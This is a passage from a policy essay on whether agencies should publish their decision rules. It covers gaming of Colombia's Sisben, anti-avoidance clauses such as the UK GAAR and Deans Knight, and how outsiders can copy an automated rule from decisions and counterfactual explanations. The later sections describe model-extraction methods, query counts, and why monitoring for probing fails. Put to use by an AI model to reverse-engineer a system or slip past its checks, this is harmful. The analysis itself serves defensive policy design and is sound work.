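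The same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk appeared on all 45,000 records, which suggests that officials were responsible. The jump was also larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections, where a few extra votes mattered more. Every municipality learned the formula at about the same time, so the evidence that its release caused the manipulation rests mainly on timing. If the release was the cause, hiding the formula from the public would not have helped, because the people who misused it ran the system. The formula also helped the researchers detect the fraud. They used it to recalculate the scores and found that most matched the recorded answers, so officials must usually have altered the answers rather than the final score. Colombia has since turned to verification. The fourth version of Sisben compares people's answers with 34 public and private databases, according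 to Karisma, a Colombian digital rights organisation.

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested whether a decision rule would still work once people knew it. They gave 1,557 people in Kenya a smartphone app modelled on those that lenders use to judge borrowers by their phone use. The app paid participants according to how they used their phones, which gave them a reason to change their habits. The researchers estimated how hard each habit was to change and built those estimates into the rule. When participants knew the rule, it performed better than one trained in the standard way. However, they may have tried less hard to game it than real borrowers who depended on getting a loan would.

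The study by Banerjee and colleagues was much larger, and tested what people do when they know the questions but not the formula. In 2015 Indonesia's government ran a poverty census of 25 million households. At the researchers' request, the census asked about flat-screen televisions in half of the 34 provinces, chosen at random, and about the number of rooms in the others. It also asked each province's households about either mobile phone SIM cards or toilets, depending on a second random draw.

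Six months later, a separate national survey asked about all four. Households in the provinces with the television question were 15 per cent less likely to report owning a television, but the difference had gone a year later. Retailers' figures showed no fall in television sales, and Banerjee and colleagues estimate that at least 96 per cent of the drop came from underreporting rather than from people going without a television. The SIM card question had no detectable effect on either reported or actual ownership. People who hid a television gained nothing, because the survey had no influence on benefits and the government did not use the new questions in its formula. No province had a published formula, so the experiment cannot show how much more people would have lied, or changed what they bought, if they had known the weights.

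In Chile, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, ran a randomised trial of inspections of vendors who sold fish illegally, and sent mystery shoppers every day to see who was still selling it. Predictable inspections were less effective than unpredictable ones. Frequent inspections were also less effective, because each visit taught vendors more about avoiding fines. In an earlier version of the paper, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2019) report that a simple information campaign for consumers achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best inspection scheme and was almost as cost-effective. The government chose to expand the campaign.

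The four studies differ in what people knew about the rule and how easily they could act on it. Colombian officials knew the exact formula, could change thousands of answers at a keyboard, and stood to gain votes. An Indonesian family knew only that televisions might count. It would have lost nothing by lying about owning one, but giving one up would have been a real sacrifice for an uncertain reward. The Kenyan rule could be public because its designers had allowed for how hard each change would be to make. In Chile, vendors could learn a fixed schedule by watching the inspectors, but they couldn't predict the next surprise visit from the last one. A secret formula is more like the fixed schedule, because people can work it out once enough of them have seen its results.

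### How a court and a city treated the gaming argument

The Dutch state used a system called SyRI to combine records from several public bodies and flag people for investigation of benefit and tax fraud. It would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could then adjust their behaviour. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that combating fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the legislation was not transparent enough for anyone to verify how the system worked and that its safeguards did not make up for this. The court did not order the state to publish the model. On this reasoning, a government might still keep some indicators confidential if an independent body could examine them.

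Rotterdam, by contrast, released a model it had used from 2017 to 2021 to rank welfare recipients for investigation. It gave the model to Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, who published an analysis with the magazine *WIRED* in 2023. The model had 315 inputs, including age, sex and command of Dutch, and the journalists could calculate how each one affected a person's score. Few recipients could use this information to avoid an investigation, because such facts are hard to change, but it gave them strong grounds to object to the model. The city had stopped using the model before releasing it, so the case does not show how people would respond to the release of a model still in use.

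### Choosing how much to disclose

Before deciding to keep a rule secret, an agency should consider who will find out anyway. Staff, contractors and anyone they tell will know the rule. Brokers and organised groups can reconstruct much of it by pooling results. Ghalme and colleagues note, for example, that German volunteers collected people's credit records to work out the secret score of SCHUFA, a credit agency. Someone who applies once and knows no other applicants is the least likely to find out.

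Suppose hiding one criterion keeps out 600 unqualified applicants a year but makes 150 qualified ones fail. If a wrongful refusal does *w* times as much harm as an unjustified acceptance, secrecy is worthwhile only if *w* is less than 4. Now suppose 400 of the 600 use brokers, who work out the criterion. Secrecy then keeps out only 200, while the 150 qualified applicants, who have no broker, still fail. The limit falls to about 1.3. For a benefit that pays someone's rent, most people would put *w* higher than that, so the agency should publish the criterion.

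An agency should therefore publish its criteria by default and justify each exception separately. It can safely publish criteria based on facts that people cannot easily change, or that it can confirm from someone else's records. For the rent supplement, that covers age, income that appears in tax records, and rent paid to an unrelated landlord. The agency should also publish every condition set by law, even one that is easy to fake, because people cannot claim a right whose terms they don't know.

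Partial publication suits a criterion that is easy for applicants to alter, hard to verify and can't yet be replaced. The agency says what it looks at and what evidence it wants, but withholds the exact weight. Podimata describes work by Cohen and others on a more precise version, in which the decider releases just enough for qualified people to pass without telling unqualified people how to imitate them. Their model assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about the rule. A broker's clients already know more than other applicants, so the same partial release could tell them enough to game the rule while leaving others unsure what it requires.

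When the agency can verify a fact only at some expense, announced random checks are better than a hidden trigger because they work even when everyone knows about them. The agency should publish the rate of checks and the penalty, and keep secret only which claims it will check next.

Full secrecy suits only information that soon loses its value, such as the date of an inspection or the signs of a forgery that investigators are still tracing. The agency should set an expiry date for each secret and record everyone who has seen it, since insiders may have the most to gain from using it. An independent reviewer should be able to see all the secret information. If a single leak would make a criterion permanently useless, the agency should start looking for a replacement now.

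## Publishing the rule and adding an anti-avoidance clause

An agency that publishes its criteria has to expect some people to meet them in ways that defeat their purpose. Taxpayers, for example, need to see the tax rules to work out what they owe, but advisers can use the same rules to design avoidance schemes. Many countries therefore add a general anti-avoidance rule, which denies a tax benefit to arrangements that meet the letter of the detailed rules but defeat their purpose.

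An anti-avoidance clause limits a freedom that British taxpayers had long taken for granted. In the Duke of Westminster's case of 1936, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay the least tax the law allows. Freedman (2004), in *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility*, argued that only legislation could definitively qualify that principle. Parliament passed such legislation, the "general anti-abuse rule", in Part 5 of the *Finance Act 2013*.

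### The UK rule step by step

To use the rule, an official at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, first identifies a tax advantage, such as a lower bill, a later payment or a larger refund. She then considers whether it would be reasonable to conclude, from all the circumstances, that getting the advantage was the main purpose of the arrangements, or one of the main purposes. Plenty of ordinary behaviour meets these first two conditions, such as paying into a pension mostly for the tax relief.

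The pension saver is safe because the rule applies only to arrangements that are also abusive, meaning that they "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action" in relation to the tax provisions concerned. Lawyers call this the double reasonableness test. The official has to show that nobody could reasonably defend the scheme, so the taxpayer wins if sensible people disagree. *Draft GAAR double reasonableness test* (Hatjantonas, 2012) traces the idea to Graham Aaronson, the barrister whose study led to the rule. Aaronson proposed protecting anything that one could reasonably regard as a reasonable exercise of the choices that the tax Acts offer.

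Under the *Finance Act 2013*, the official must consider whether the results fit the principles and policy behind the provisions, whether the taxpayer took contrived or abnormal steps, and whether the aim was to exploit a shortcoming in the law. A tax loss much larger than the economic loss may indicate abuse, but only if it is reasonable to assume that the legislature did not anticipate that result. If HMRC had accepted the practice when the taxpayer adopted it, that is evidence against abuse.

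HMRC generally has to refer the arrangements to an advisory panel before it can issue a final notice cancelling the tax advantage. HMRC's *Information about the General Anti-Abuse Rule* describes the panel as a committee of independent tax specialists. The panel's opinion is not binding, but a court must take it into account. In court, HMRC has to prove that the arrangements are abusive and that its adjustments to the tax bill are just and reasonable. Since 2016, a taxpayer who claimed the advantage in a filed return can also face a penalty of 60 per cent of its value if HMRC cancels it under the rule.

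### The Deans Knight case

In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a company that had met a precise rule exactly. The company, originally a drug research and food supplement business called Forbes Medi-Tech, had about $90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions and credits, but too little income to use them. Canadian law lets a company carry losses forward to later years, but under section 111(5) of the Income Tax Act, it generally loses that right if someone acquires control of it, unless it continues the same or a similar business. Canadian courts had long taken "control" to mean owning enough shares to elect a majority of the board.

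A venture capital firm, Matco, found a way to use the losses without owning that many shares. Forbes moved its existing business into a new parent company. Matco bought a debenture (a form of loan) that it could convert into some of Forbes's voting shares and all the non-voting shares held by the parent. It also got a contract that let Forbes and the parent do very little without its consent. Matco then found a fund manager to raise money through Forbes, which changed its name to Deans Knight and became an investment business. Deans Knight claimed nearly $65 million in deductions for 2009 to 2012, according to a plain-language summary by Supreme Court of Canada staff.

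The court had to decide whether there was a tax benefit, whether the transactions that produced it were avoidance transactions, and whether they were abusive. The Tax Court had found a benefit and avoidance, but no abuse. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to one, that there was abuse as well. Justice Rowe, for the majority, distinguished the reason for a provision from the means the legislature chose to carry it out. Here the means was voting control, and the reason was to stop outsiders from buying a company to use its losses against the income of a different business for new shareholders. Matco had used a contract to achieve the result that the provision was meant to prevent.

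Justice Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test of control, and that a highly foreseeable gap in a carefully drafted provision is more likely to be intentional. In her view, the majority had replaced that test with one that gave judges unbounded discretion. The majority accepted that some uncertainty was unavoidable, and required the abuse to be clear. It also observed that most transactions have no tax motive, and that the voting test still gives a clear answer for those.

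*Deans Knight* shows that the result can depend on how a court describes a provision's purpose. If the purpose of section 111(5) is to restrict the use of losses after a change in voting control, as Justice Côté thought, Matco did nothing wrong. If it is to stop trade in companies that have losses, Matco's scheme is a clear abuse.

### Variations in other countries

Other tax systems use similar ingredients in different proportions.

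| Rule | Purpose test | Further test | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2013 | Tax advantage was a main purpose | No one could reasonably regard the arrangements as a reasonable course of action | 60% of the advantage |
| US, section 7701(o), 2010 | Taxpayer needs a substantial purpose apart from federal income tax | The transaction must also change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way | 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the facts |
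| Australia, Part IVA, 1981 | Tax benefit was someone's sole or dominant purpose, judged objectively | None, apart from an exception for certain choices that the Act expressly offers | 50% of the shortfall, or 25% if the taxpayer's position was reasonably arguable |
| Canada, as amended in 2024 | Tax benefit was one of the main purposes | Misuse of a provision or abuse of the Act as a whole | 25% of the benefit, unless the taxpayer disclosed the transaction |

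The American economic substance doctrine is an old judicial test that Congress wrote into the tax code. A transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer must have a substantial non-tax purpose for it. If either element is missing, the transaction fails, and the taxpayer cannot escape the penalty by showing that she acted in good faith on professional advice. Choi, in *The substantive canons of tax law*, criticises the traditional tests because they weigh the facts of a case but ignore the statute that the taxpayer used. Some judges consider the statute anyway, so results are inconsistent. Choi would turn the tests into presumptions that the statute's text or purpose can rebut.

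Canada's amendments also made a significant lack of economic substance an important sign of abuse. A new preamble says the rule can apply whether or not anyone foresaw the strategy, which weakens Justice Côté's argument about foreseeable gaps. *Deans Knight Income Corp* (Suarez, Goldbach and Egberts, 2023) had treated the government's victory as a reason to rethink the amendments while they were still proposed.

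### Why precise rules need a broad clause

The American tax scholar David Weisbach explained in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) why precise rules invite avoidance. A simple rule gives good results in common cases and bad ones in a few unusual cases. In most areas of law, these cases stay rare, so the legislature can ignore them. But taxpayers can look for the unusual cases and rearrange their affairs to fit them.

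The same can happen with the example agency's wage top-up for people in steady part-time work, which requires sixteen hours a week over four weeks. Perhaps twenty applicants a year happen to have their hours bunched into those weeks, too few to justify a new regulation. Once a broker notices the gap, the number might rise to 600. The agency can write a rule against bunching, but it will need exceptions for illness and seasonal work, which the broker can also exploit. A general clause lets the agency keep the simple rule and deal with the broker separately.

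In *Making tax law more certain*, Braithwaite disputes the usual view that broad clauses sacrifice certainty for this flexibility. The paper argues that rules give certainty in simple, stable areas, but that in complex and changing ones the law should make general principles binding and use detailed rules to help apply them. If a rule and a principle conflict, the principle prevails. An adviser then gains little by finding two rules that interact oddly, and an honest taxpayer can rely on the principle without mastering every exception. The argument is weaker where the rules are few and stable, as they are for many benefits. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* adds that regular discussion among tax officials, practitioners, judges and academics can make the principles more predictable.

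Freedman sees legitimacy as the main advantage of a general principle set out in statute. Judges were already stretching their powers of interpretation to defeat artificial schemes, and a statute would give them Parliament's authority to do so. Freedman does not claim that the principle would provide certainty, and thinks certainty is the wrong test. The existing law did not provide it either. In one case, a company in the Barclays group bought a gas pipeline from the Irish Gas Board and leased it straight back to claim a tax allowance. An experienced High Court judge rejected the claim, but an equally experienced Court of Appeal allowed it.

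For an automated decision, the legislature has to state the law's purpose. If the agency chose the purpose, officials could add conditions to the law by describing that purpose more narrowly.

### Three objections

Uncertainty is the most common complaint. Phillips and Stewart (2013), in *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance*, observed that people whose affairs did not match an example in the guidance or an established practice still could not be sure whether the rule applied to them. *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?* notes in reply that even the most specific rules have borderline cases. A specific rule usually has fewer of them, however. A practical remedy is advance clearance, in which the authority rules on a plan before the taxpayer carries it out. Canada and Australia offer such rulings, while the UK has no formal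 clearance procedure for its general rule. A schemer could also use clearance to find out what the rule allows, by submitting one variation after another. An authority can limit this by ruling only on real plans by named people, and by publishing the rulings without names so that everyone can learn from them.

Others object to the discretion that such a clause gives officials. According to *Bill Dodwell comments on the GAAR guidance*, three safeguards narrow the broad wording of the British rule: HMRC's burden of proof, the double reasonableness test and the panel. But the panel's members strongly influence what counts as reasonable. Tax Research UK's *The new general anti-abuse rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) complained that members came from private tax practice and the tax departments of big companies, and were likely to be more tolerant of avoidance than the public.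 According to HMRC's *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel*, HMRC's commissioners appoint the chair and members, so a taxpayer might suspect the opposite bias. A benefits panel would need people who know how low-paid shift work is organised, as well as lawyers and officials.

The hardest objection to answer is that people may be penalised without clear warning. Early HMRC guidance told taxpayers to apply the rule to their own returns, even if they had received no notice and the panel had given no opinion. The British procedure partly answers this objection, because HMRC must notify taxpayers before it refers their cases to the panel, and those who give up the tax advantage at that stage escape the 60 per cent penalty. Freedman suggests a better dividing line. She would use a broad principle to decide whether avoidance works, but wants clear rules about evasion, which can lead to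 prosecution and typically involves concealment. An agency could likewise use a purpose clause to take back a benefit, but punish only lies and concealment.

### Whether such rules change behaviour

Lawyers have written far more about the wording of these rules than researchers have about their effects. One discouraging example comes from Australia, where a general anti-avoidance clause, Part IVA, had been in force since 1981. In the 1990s many Australians still put money into mass-marketed schemes that promised large tax deductions, which the tax office later disallowed. A general clause may have little effect on people who have never heard of it and rely on a promoter. People who feel unfairly treated may also resist more once the tax office acts, but that would be hard to establish, since a large, unexpected bill might cause both resentment and refusal to pay.

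The effect of the UK rule is hard to isolate because it took effect for everyone at once, in July 2013, and Parliament introduced other measures against avoidance in the following years. The panel's published opinions are also a poor measure of the effect. HMRC's *Tax avoidance* (2017) states that the department publishes an opinion only if it can make the taxpayer anonymous. No opinion exists on a scheme that an adviser dropped before selling it, so a perfect deterrent would leave no cases to count.

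The penalty does more to discourage people from defending a bad scheme than from trying one. If a scheme saves 100 in tax and costs 10 in fees, then without a penalty it is profitable on average unless HMRC has more than a 90 per cent chance of defeating it. A 60 per cent penalty lowers that threshold to about 56 per cent. But a taxpayer who plans to give in as soon as HMRC writes to her won't pay the penalty, so her threshold stays at 90 per cent.

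### A clause for the example agency

The agency could publish the conditions for its wage top-up in full and ask the legislature to add this clause, which adapts the British model:

1. The purpose of the top-up is to support people who work part-time on a steady basis.
2. The agency may refuse or stop the top-up if an applicant meets the hours condition only because of an arrangement, if meeting the condition was a main purpose of the arrangement, and if nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable way to qualify, given the purpose in paragraph 1.
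3. The agency must consider whether the hours continued afterwards, whether the steps make sense apart from the top-up, and whether it has accepted the same practice before.
4. The agency must prove every part of paragraph 2. An official must make the decision personally, after giving the applicant the evidence and 28 days to answer.
5. If the applicant disputes the finding, the agency must obtain the opinion of an independent panel. It must pay the top-up in the meantime, but may recover it later.
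6. The agency may impose a penalty only if the applicant gave false information or concealed facts that it asked for.
7. An applicant may ask in advance whether a planned change in her hours would breach paragraph 2. If she described the facts truthfully, the answer binds the agency.

The clause differs from the British rule mainly because it affects different people. A company like Deans Knight can pay lawyers to argue its case in three courts, while a part-time cleaner who loses her top-up for two months may fall behind with the rent. The agency therefore keeps paying during a dispute and imposes no penalty for a scheme that was open but unsuccessful.

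An honest applicant who works fourteen hours a week might read the published rule and take a permanent two-hour shift mainly to qualify. A clause based only on motive would exclude her, but she keeps the top-up because regular extra work is what the benefit is meant to support. If her employer cancels the shift two months later, her records will look suspicious, but the employer can confirm why her hours fell.

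A borderline applicant works twelve to twenty hours a week, averaging fifteen. She waits for the busy season before applying and swaps one shift with a colleague to bring her weakest week up to sixteen. One official might call this gaming, while another might say that choosing when to apply is normal and that people with irregular hours have to swap shifts. Since both views are reasonable, she keeps the top-up. If many people do the same and the agency objects, it should ask for a better rule, such as an average over 26 weeks, and leave the clause alone.

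The abusive applicant also works fourteen hours a week. On a broker's advice, she and her employer move eight hours from the next month into the four weeks that count, so she works sixteen hours a week during those four weeks and twelve during the next four. They do this again each time the agency reviews her claim, and thirty colleagues follow the same plan. Every payslip is accurate, but her average is still fourteen hours, the rearrangement has no purpose apart from the top-up, and nobody could reasonably call the result steady work at sixteen hours. The agency can refuse the top-up, but it cannot fine her if she answered its questions truthfully.

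### What the clause demands of the agency

The automated system can flag applicants whose hours fall after they qualify, but hours fall for many reasons, so someone has to read the rosters, ask the employer and decide what the arrangement was for. In the example, the staff can review 3,000 cases a year and receive 2,000 appeals, which leaves time for 1,000 more reviews. If one inquiry into purpose takes as long as five reviews, they can carry out 200 inquiries a year. If 600 people game the rule independently, the agency can examine at most a third of them.

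The clause is much more useful against brokers, because many of their clients use the same arrangement. The *Finance Act 2013* lets HMRC group equivalent arrangements and rely on a panel opinion about one of them. If 400 of the 600 used one of ten templates, the agency could begin with ten test cases. Each of the other clients would still need a chance to show that her case was different, perhaps because she had kept the longer hours.

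The official must also give reasons that a reviewer can check: the purpose of the rule, the steps the applicant took, the evidence of why the applicant took them, and why no reasonable person could defend them. "Your application appears to be an attempt to game the system" would not be enough, because a reviewer could not check it and an official could easily send it to someone who had simply read the published criteria carefully.

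Detailed reasons will help other people game the rule. If the agency relies on an email in which the broker mentions the top-up, later brokers will stop mentioning top-ups in writing. Employers may supply letters claiming that a stocktake or a staff shortage explained the extra hours. An applicant who is gaming the rule may appeal just to receive a few more months of payments that the agency will struggle to recover, so the panel needs a short deadline.

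The agency can reduce these problems by relying more on what happened than on what people said about their motives. A letter about a stocktake is easy to write. The applicant would have to keep working the hours to make them look steady, and after enough months she would be doing what the top-up was meant to reward.

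## Estimating how much repeated applications and appeals reveal

Every decision an agency makes reveals a little about the weight or threshold it withholds. The agency can estimate how many decisions outsiders would need to see to work out the rest, and so how long the secret is likely to last. The price of opacity also depends on how many decisions people have seen, because those who have seen few misjudge a secret rule more often than those who have seen many.

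### Counting yes-or-no answers

Suppose a rule has one hidden pass mark, which could be any whole number from 1 to 1,000, and an applicant can submit any score she likes. She first tries 500. Acceptance means the pass mark is 500 or lower, and refusal means it is higher, so 500 possibilities remain either way. Trying the middle of those leaves 250. Ten tries are enough to find the mark, because ten halvings divide the number of possibilities by 1,024.

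A real applicant has only one true score, so she gets one answer, and probably not the most useful one for locating the cutoff. But the combined results of two hundred applicants with randomly scattered scores would still narrow the cutoff to a gap of about ten points, on average, between the highest refused score and the lowest accepted one.

Most rules have more than one criterion. In a linear rule, the decider multiplies the score on each criterion by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a pass mark. A rule with 20 criteria has 20 weights and a pass mark, but doubling all of them changes no decision, so an outsider has only 20 independent numbers to find. If each number could take 1,000 values, there would be 1,000²⁰ possible rules. A yes-or-no answer is guaranteed to eliminate at most half of them, so finding the right one takes about 200 answers. Finding each number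 to one part in a million takes about 400. The number of answers needed is roughly the number of criteria multiplied by the number of halvings needed to find each number to the desired precision.

These counts assume that someone chooses each question well. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) also works out what follows from answers to questions that nobody chose, such as old decisions. If a linear rule refuses an applicant with features (4, 3) and accepts one with (6, 6), it must also refuse anyone with (2, 0). Going from (6, 6) to (4, 3) lowers the applicant's score, and the same change again, from (4, 3) to (2, 0), lowers it further. A few old decisions can therefore determine many future ones without revealing any of the weights.

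### What one counterfactual explanation reveals

A counterfactual explanation has the form "you would have been accepted if these facts had been different". Suppose a linear rule uses two criteria, *x* and *y*, and the agency tells a refused applicant with (4, 3) that the nearest acceptable case is (5, 5).

The boundary of a linear rule with two criteria is a straight line, and the shortest route from a point to a straight line meets it at a right angle. The route from (4, 3) to (5, 5) goes 1 across and 2 up. The boundary therefore passes through (5, 5) at a right angle to that direction, which means that every point on it satisfies

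1 × (*x* − 5) + 2 × (*y* − 5) = 0, or *x* + 2*y* = 15

The applicant's total was 4 + 6 = 10, and the agency refused her, so the rule accepts people when *x* + 2*y* ≥ 15. One letter has revealed the whole rule, and anyone who reads it can calculate that a person with (8, 3) has a total of 14 and needs one more point of *x* or half a point more of *y*. With yes-or-no answers alone, finding this rule to one part in 1,000 would take about 20 well-chosen questions.

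Otto and colleagues prove that one such answer is enough however many criteria a linear rule has. Their proof depends on several assumptions:

- The rule is linear, or turns a linear total into a probability, as logistic regression does.
- "Nearest" means ordinary straight-line distance, on scales the reader knows.
- The agency reports the exact nearest case, without rounding or approximation.
- Every criterion can take any value, which excludes yes-or-no facts and facts that nobody can change, such as age.

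How much each answer reveals depends heavily on the choice of distance. With city-block distance, which adds up the changes in each criterion, the nearest acceptable case to (4, 3) is (4, 5.5), because raising *y* gains the missing five points with the smallest total change. This shows a reader one point on the boundary and that *y* counts for at least as much as *x*, but not how much more. The rule might be *x* + 2*y* ≥ 15 or simply *y* ≥ 5.5. Otto and colleagues show that, with this distance, one more answer than there are criteria is enough to determine the rule, except from unlucky starting points.

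An agency could also add a safety margin to its advice, so that applicants who follow it pass comfortably. Anyone who knows the margin can subtract it to find the boundary. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) shows that even an unknown margin does little to protect a linear rule if the system explains acceptances as well as refusals. Someone can ask what would turn the suggested case back into a refusal, and the boundary lies halfway between the two answers. Few agencies tell successful applicants how they could have failed, so this is mainly a risk for automated services that explain any case on request.

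Numerical scores also help outsiders work out a rule. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Tramèr and others showed in 2016 that many commercial prediction services disclosed enough information, such as confidence scores, for outsiders to copy linear rules and decision trees efficiently. If an agency reports each applicant's exact total and the pass mark, each decision letter gives one equation, and a rule with 20 criteria has only 20 unknown weights.

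| What each answer contains | Answers needed for a linear rule with 20 criteria |
|---|---|
| Accepted or refused | About 200 well-chosen ones, for precision of one part in 1,000 |
| Exact total, with a known pass mark | 20 from applicants whose facts differ enough |
| Nearest acceptable case, by city-block distance | 21 well-chosen ones |
| Nearest acceptable case, by ordinary distance | 1 |

### Experiments on more complicated rules

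Many automated systems are not linear. The evidence on those comes mainly from experiments in model extraction, which means building a copy of a decision system from its outputs. Researchers measure success by fidelity, the share of cases in which the copy and the original agree. Fidelity can be high even when the copy is useless. The example agency accepts 90 per cent of applications, so a copy that accepts everyone has a fidelity of 90 per cent but doesn't help a broker predict which applications the agency will reject.

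Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, were the first to study what this kind of explanation reveals. They trained small neural networks on three public datasets: American census records to predict high incomes, records of Florida offenders to predict reoffending (COMPAS), and records of Taiwanese credit card users to predict default. They asked each network for decisions and counterfactual explanations, and trained a copy on the answers. With 250 queries, fidelity was about 90 per cent or higher on all three datasets. With 1,000, it was about 94 per cent on the census data, 93 on the offender data and 98 on the credit card data. Knowing the original network's design did not make the copy significantly better.

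A comparison copy of the census model, trained on 8,059 outcomes without explanations, reached only 81 per cent. That is low for so many cases, and the gap may partly reflect how the researchers trained that copy. In Wang and colleagues' later experiments, explanations helped less as the number of queries grew.

Copiers can also use explanations inefficiently. Someone who treats the refusal at (4, 3) and the acceptable case at (5, 5) as two ordinary examples would naturally guess that the boundary is midway between them, at *x* + 2*y* = 12.5. The copy then wrongly accepts everyone with a total from 12.5 up to 15. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, avoided this error by training the copy to treat each explanation as a point close to the boundary. Their system explained only refusals, as a lender or a benefits agency would. With 400 queries,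 the copies reached 94 to 99 per cent fidelity on people from four datasets, against 89 to 92 per cent for the earlier method. Limiting the explanations to facts that people can change made little difference: on one set of home-loan data, fidelity after 200 queries was 95 per cent with the limit and 96 without it.

Dissanayake and Dutta's theory suggests that rules with many criteria are harder to copy. If the boundary is smooth and the region of accepted cases has no dents or holes, the copy's average error across all possible cases shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−2/(*d* − 1)), where *n* is the number of explanations and *d* the number of criteria. With three criteria, doubling the number of explanations halves the error. With 20, halving the error takes roughly 700 times as many. Even so, the copies in the experiments with 400 queries agreed with the originals on 90 to 96 per cent of cases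 spread evenly over the whole range. A broker can also use a copy that is wrong about combinations of facts that hardly anyone has, as long as it is right about nearly everyone who applies. Copiers therefore gain a lot from knowing what typical applicants look like. When Aïvodji and colleagues took that knowledge away, fidelity on the census data after 1,000 queries fell to about 85 per cent.

Some systems can be copied exactly. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions about single criteria, such as whether income is below 20,000, and a random forest combines the results of many trees. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) reports perfect copies of random forests of 5 to 100 trees trained on the COMPAS data. The copies took an average of 74 to 148 queries, depending on the forest. Earlier methods, allowed 3,000 queries, came close to a perfect copy but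 could not guarantee one.

Two features of that experiment made the task easier. The researchers' version of the COMPAS data had only five criteria, three of them yes-or-no facts. In the worst case, the number of queries multiplies with each criterion. Nine cut-off points on each of two criteria can create 100 regions, and nine on each of four criteria can create 10,000. The method also relies on being able to ask for the nearest case with a different outcome within any chosen range. *CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that deployed systems rarely offer this. An agency that explains each refusal only to the person concerned doesn't offer it.

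Magara and colleagues also tested a vaguer kind of explanation, which ranks the criteria that most influenced a decision. Across six datasets and five types of model, copiers who used the rankings to choose their next queries gained no systematic advantage. But these simulated copiers already received a probability with every answer, so the rankings could add less than they would for someone who receives only refusals. Still, the contrast with counterfactual explanations is a reason, when choosing what reasons to give, to distinguish between naming a criterion and stating the value that would have been enough.

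### How appeals differ from automated queries

In all these experiments, the researchers could send hundreds of cases to their own models and get answers almost at once. An appeal to a public agency is slow, takes effort, and identifies the appellant. If each decision takes six weeks, ten submissions that each depend on the previous answer would take 60 weeks, and the agency may have revised the rule by then. The applicant would also need ten different sets of true facts, or would have to lie on a signed form.

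Delay is a weaker defence against a group. Aïvodji and colleagues' method does not use one answer to choose the next query, so a copier could send every query at once. If 250 people apply in the same month, they have 250 answers six weeks later.

An appeal can also reveal things that an automated answer would not, because a human reviewer gives reasons. If she writes that she accepted an employer's letter because the payslips were late, she discloses an exception that outsiders could hardly have found by comparing outcomes. When a reviewer overturns an automated refusal, a broker also learns which arguments and evidence persuade reviewers.

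However, reviewers are less consistent than programs, and a wrong answer early in a halving search puts every later question in the wrong range. Someone could guard against this by submitting similar cases to several reviewers, but that multiplies the number of appeals needed.

### How brokers defeat a limit per person

An agency might try to protect its rule by limiting how often each person can apply and appeal. Suppose it allows two applications and one appeal a year. A person acting alone then gets at most three yes-or-no answers, which can narrow 1,000 possible pass marks to 125. A broker with 200 clients can collect 600 answers, when 200 are enough to work out a linear rule with 20 criteria if the questions are well chosen. If the agency allowed only one application and no appeal, the broker would still get 200 answers, but the 500 people a year with well-founded appeals would have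 no way to correct the errors in their decisions.

The broker can't freely choose the clients' facts, so 600 of their answers reveal less than 600 well-chosen ones. But a broker doesn't need to learn the whole rule. If clients can change their facts on only two of the 20 criteria, comparing otherwise similar clients across a few dozen cases might be enough. A broker who has handled hundreds of files also knows what typical applicants look like.

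Detailed explanations reduce the number of clients a broker needs. The agency sends 10,000 refusals a year, so 250 letters are only 2.5 per cent of the annual total. If letters from real applicants were as informative as the queries in Aïvodji and colleagues' experiments, a broker who specialised in refused applicants could collect enough in about a year, and several brokers who shared files could do it sooner.

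Identity checks don't prevent this. Aïvodji and colleagues warn that a copier could avoid detection by spreading queries over several false identities, but a broker has real clients with real documents. A limit on each broker would be easy to evade, because clients can sign the forms themselves, and would also restrict advice charities.

Applicants may also pool their experiences for honest reasons. Dissanayake and Dutta point out that people may want to estimate their chances from other applicants' experiences before applying for a credit card, since each application can lower their credit score. A benefits claimant might do the same to avoid weeks of paperwork for a hopeless claim, and the agency would then have fewer such claims to decide.

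The agency can test how exposed its rule is by giving an independent analyst the files of 200 past applicants, with names removed, and asking the analyst to predict the decisions in unseen cases. It should count correct predictions separately for refusals and for people close to the boundary, because a broker's advice could change the outcome in these cases. Before sending everyone fuller refusal letters, the agency could repeat the test with them to see how much more they reveal.

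### Signs of probing

Operators of online prediction services try to detect extraction by monitoring query patterns. Magara and colleagues cite one detector, PRADA, which looks for unusual distributions of queries. Aïvodji and colleagues expect monitoring to fail against small batches of queries prepared in advance, because these look much like ordinary use. An agency that monitors its applications for similar patterns will face the same difficulty, because every likely sign of extraction also has an innocent explanation.

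| Sign | What it could mean | Ordinary behaviour that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| One person reapplies several times, changing a single fact slightly | A search for a threshold | Her hours or rent really changed, or she is following the advice in her refusal letter |
| Many applications fall just above and below one value | A group is narrowing down a pass mark | Wages and rents cluster around round numbers and legal minimums |
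| Dozens of applications share the same wording | A broker is sending in test cases | A charity or union supplied a template, or the applicants used the same AI tool |
| Appellants ask for detailed reasons, then withdraw | They wanted only the information | The reasons persuaded them, or they became ill or found work |
| Many applications come from one address or device | One organiser controls them | The applicants live in a hostel or used a library computer |
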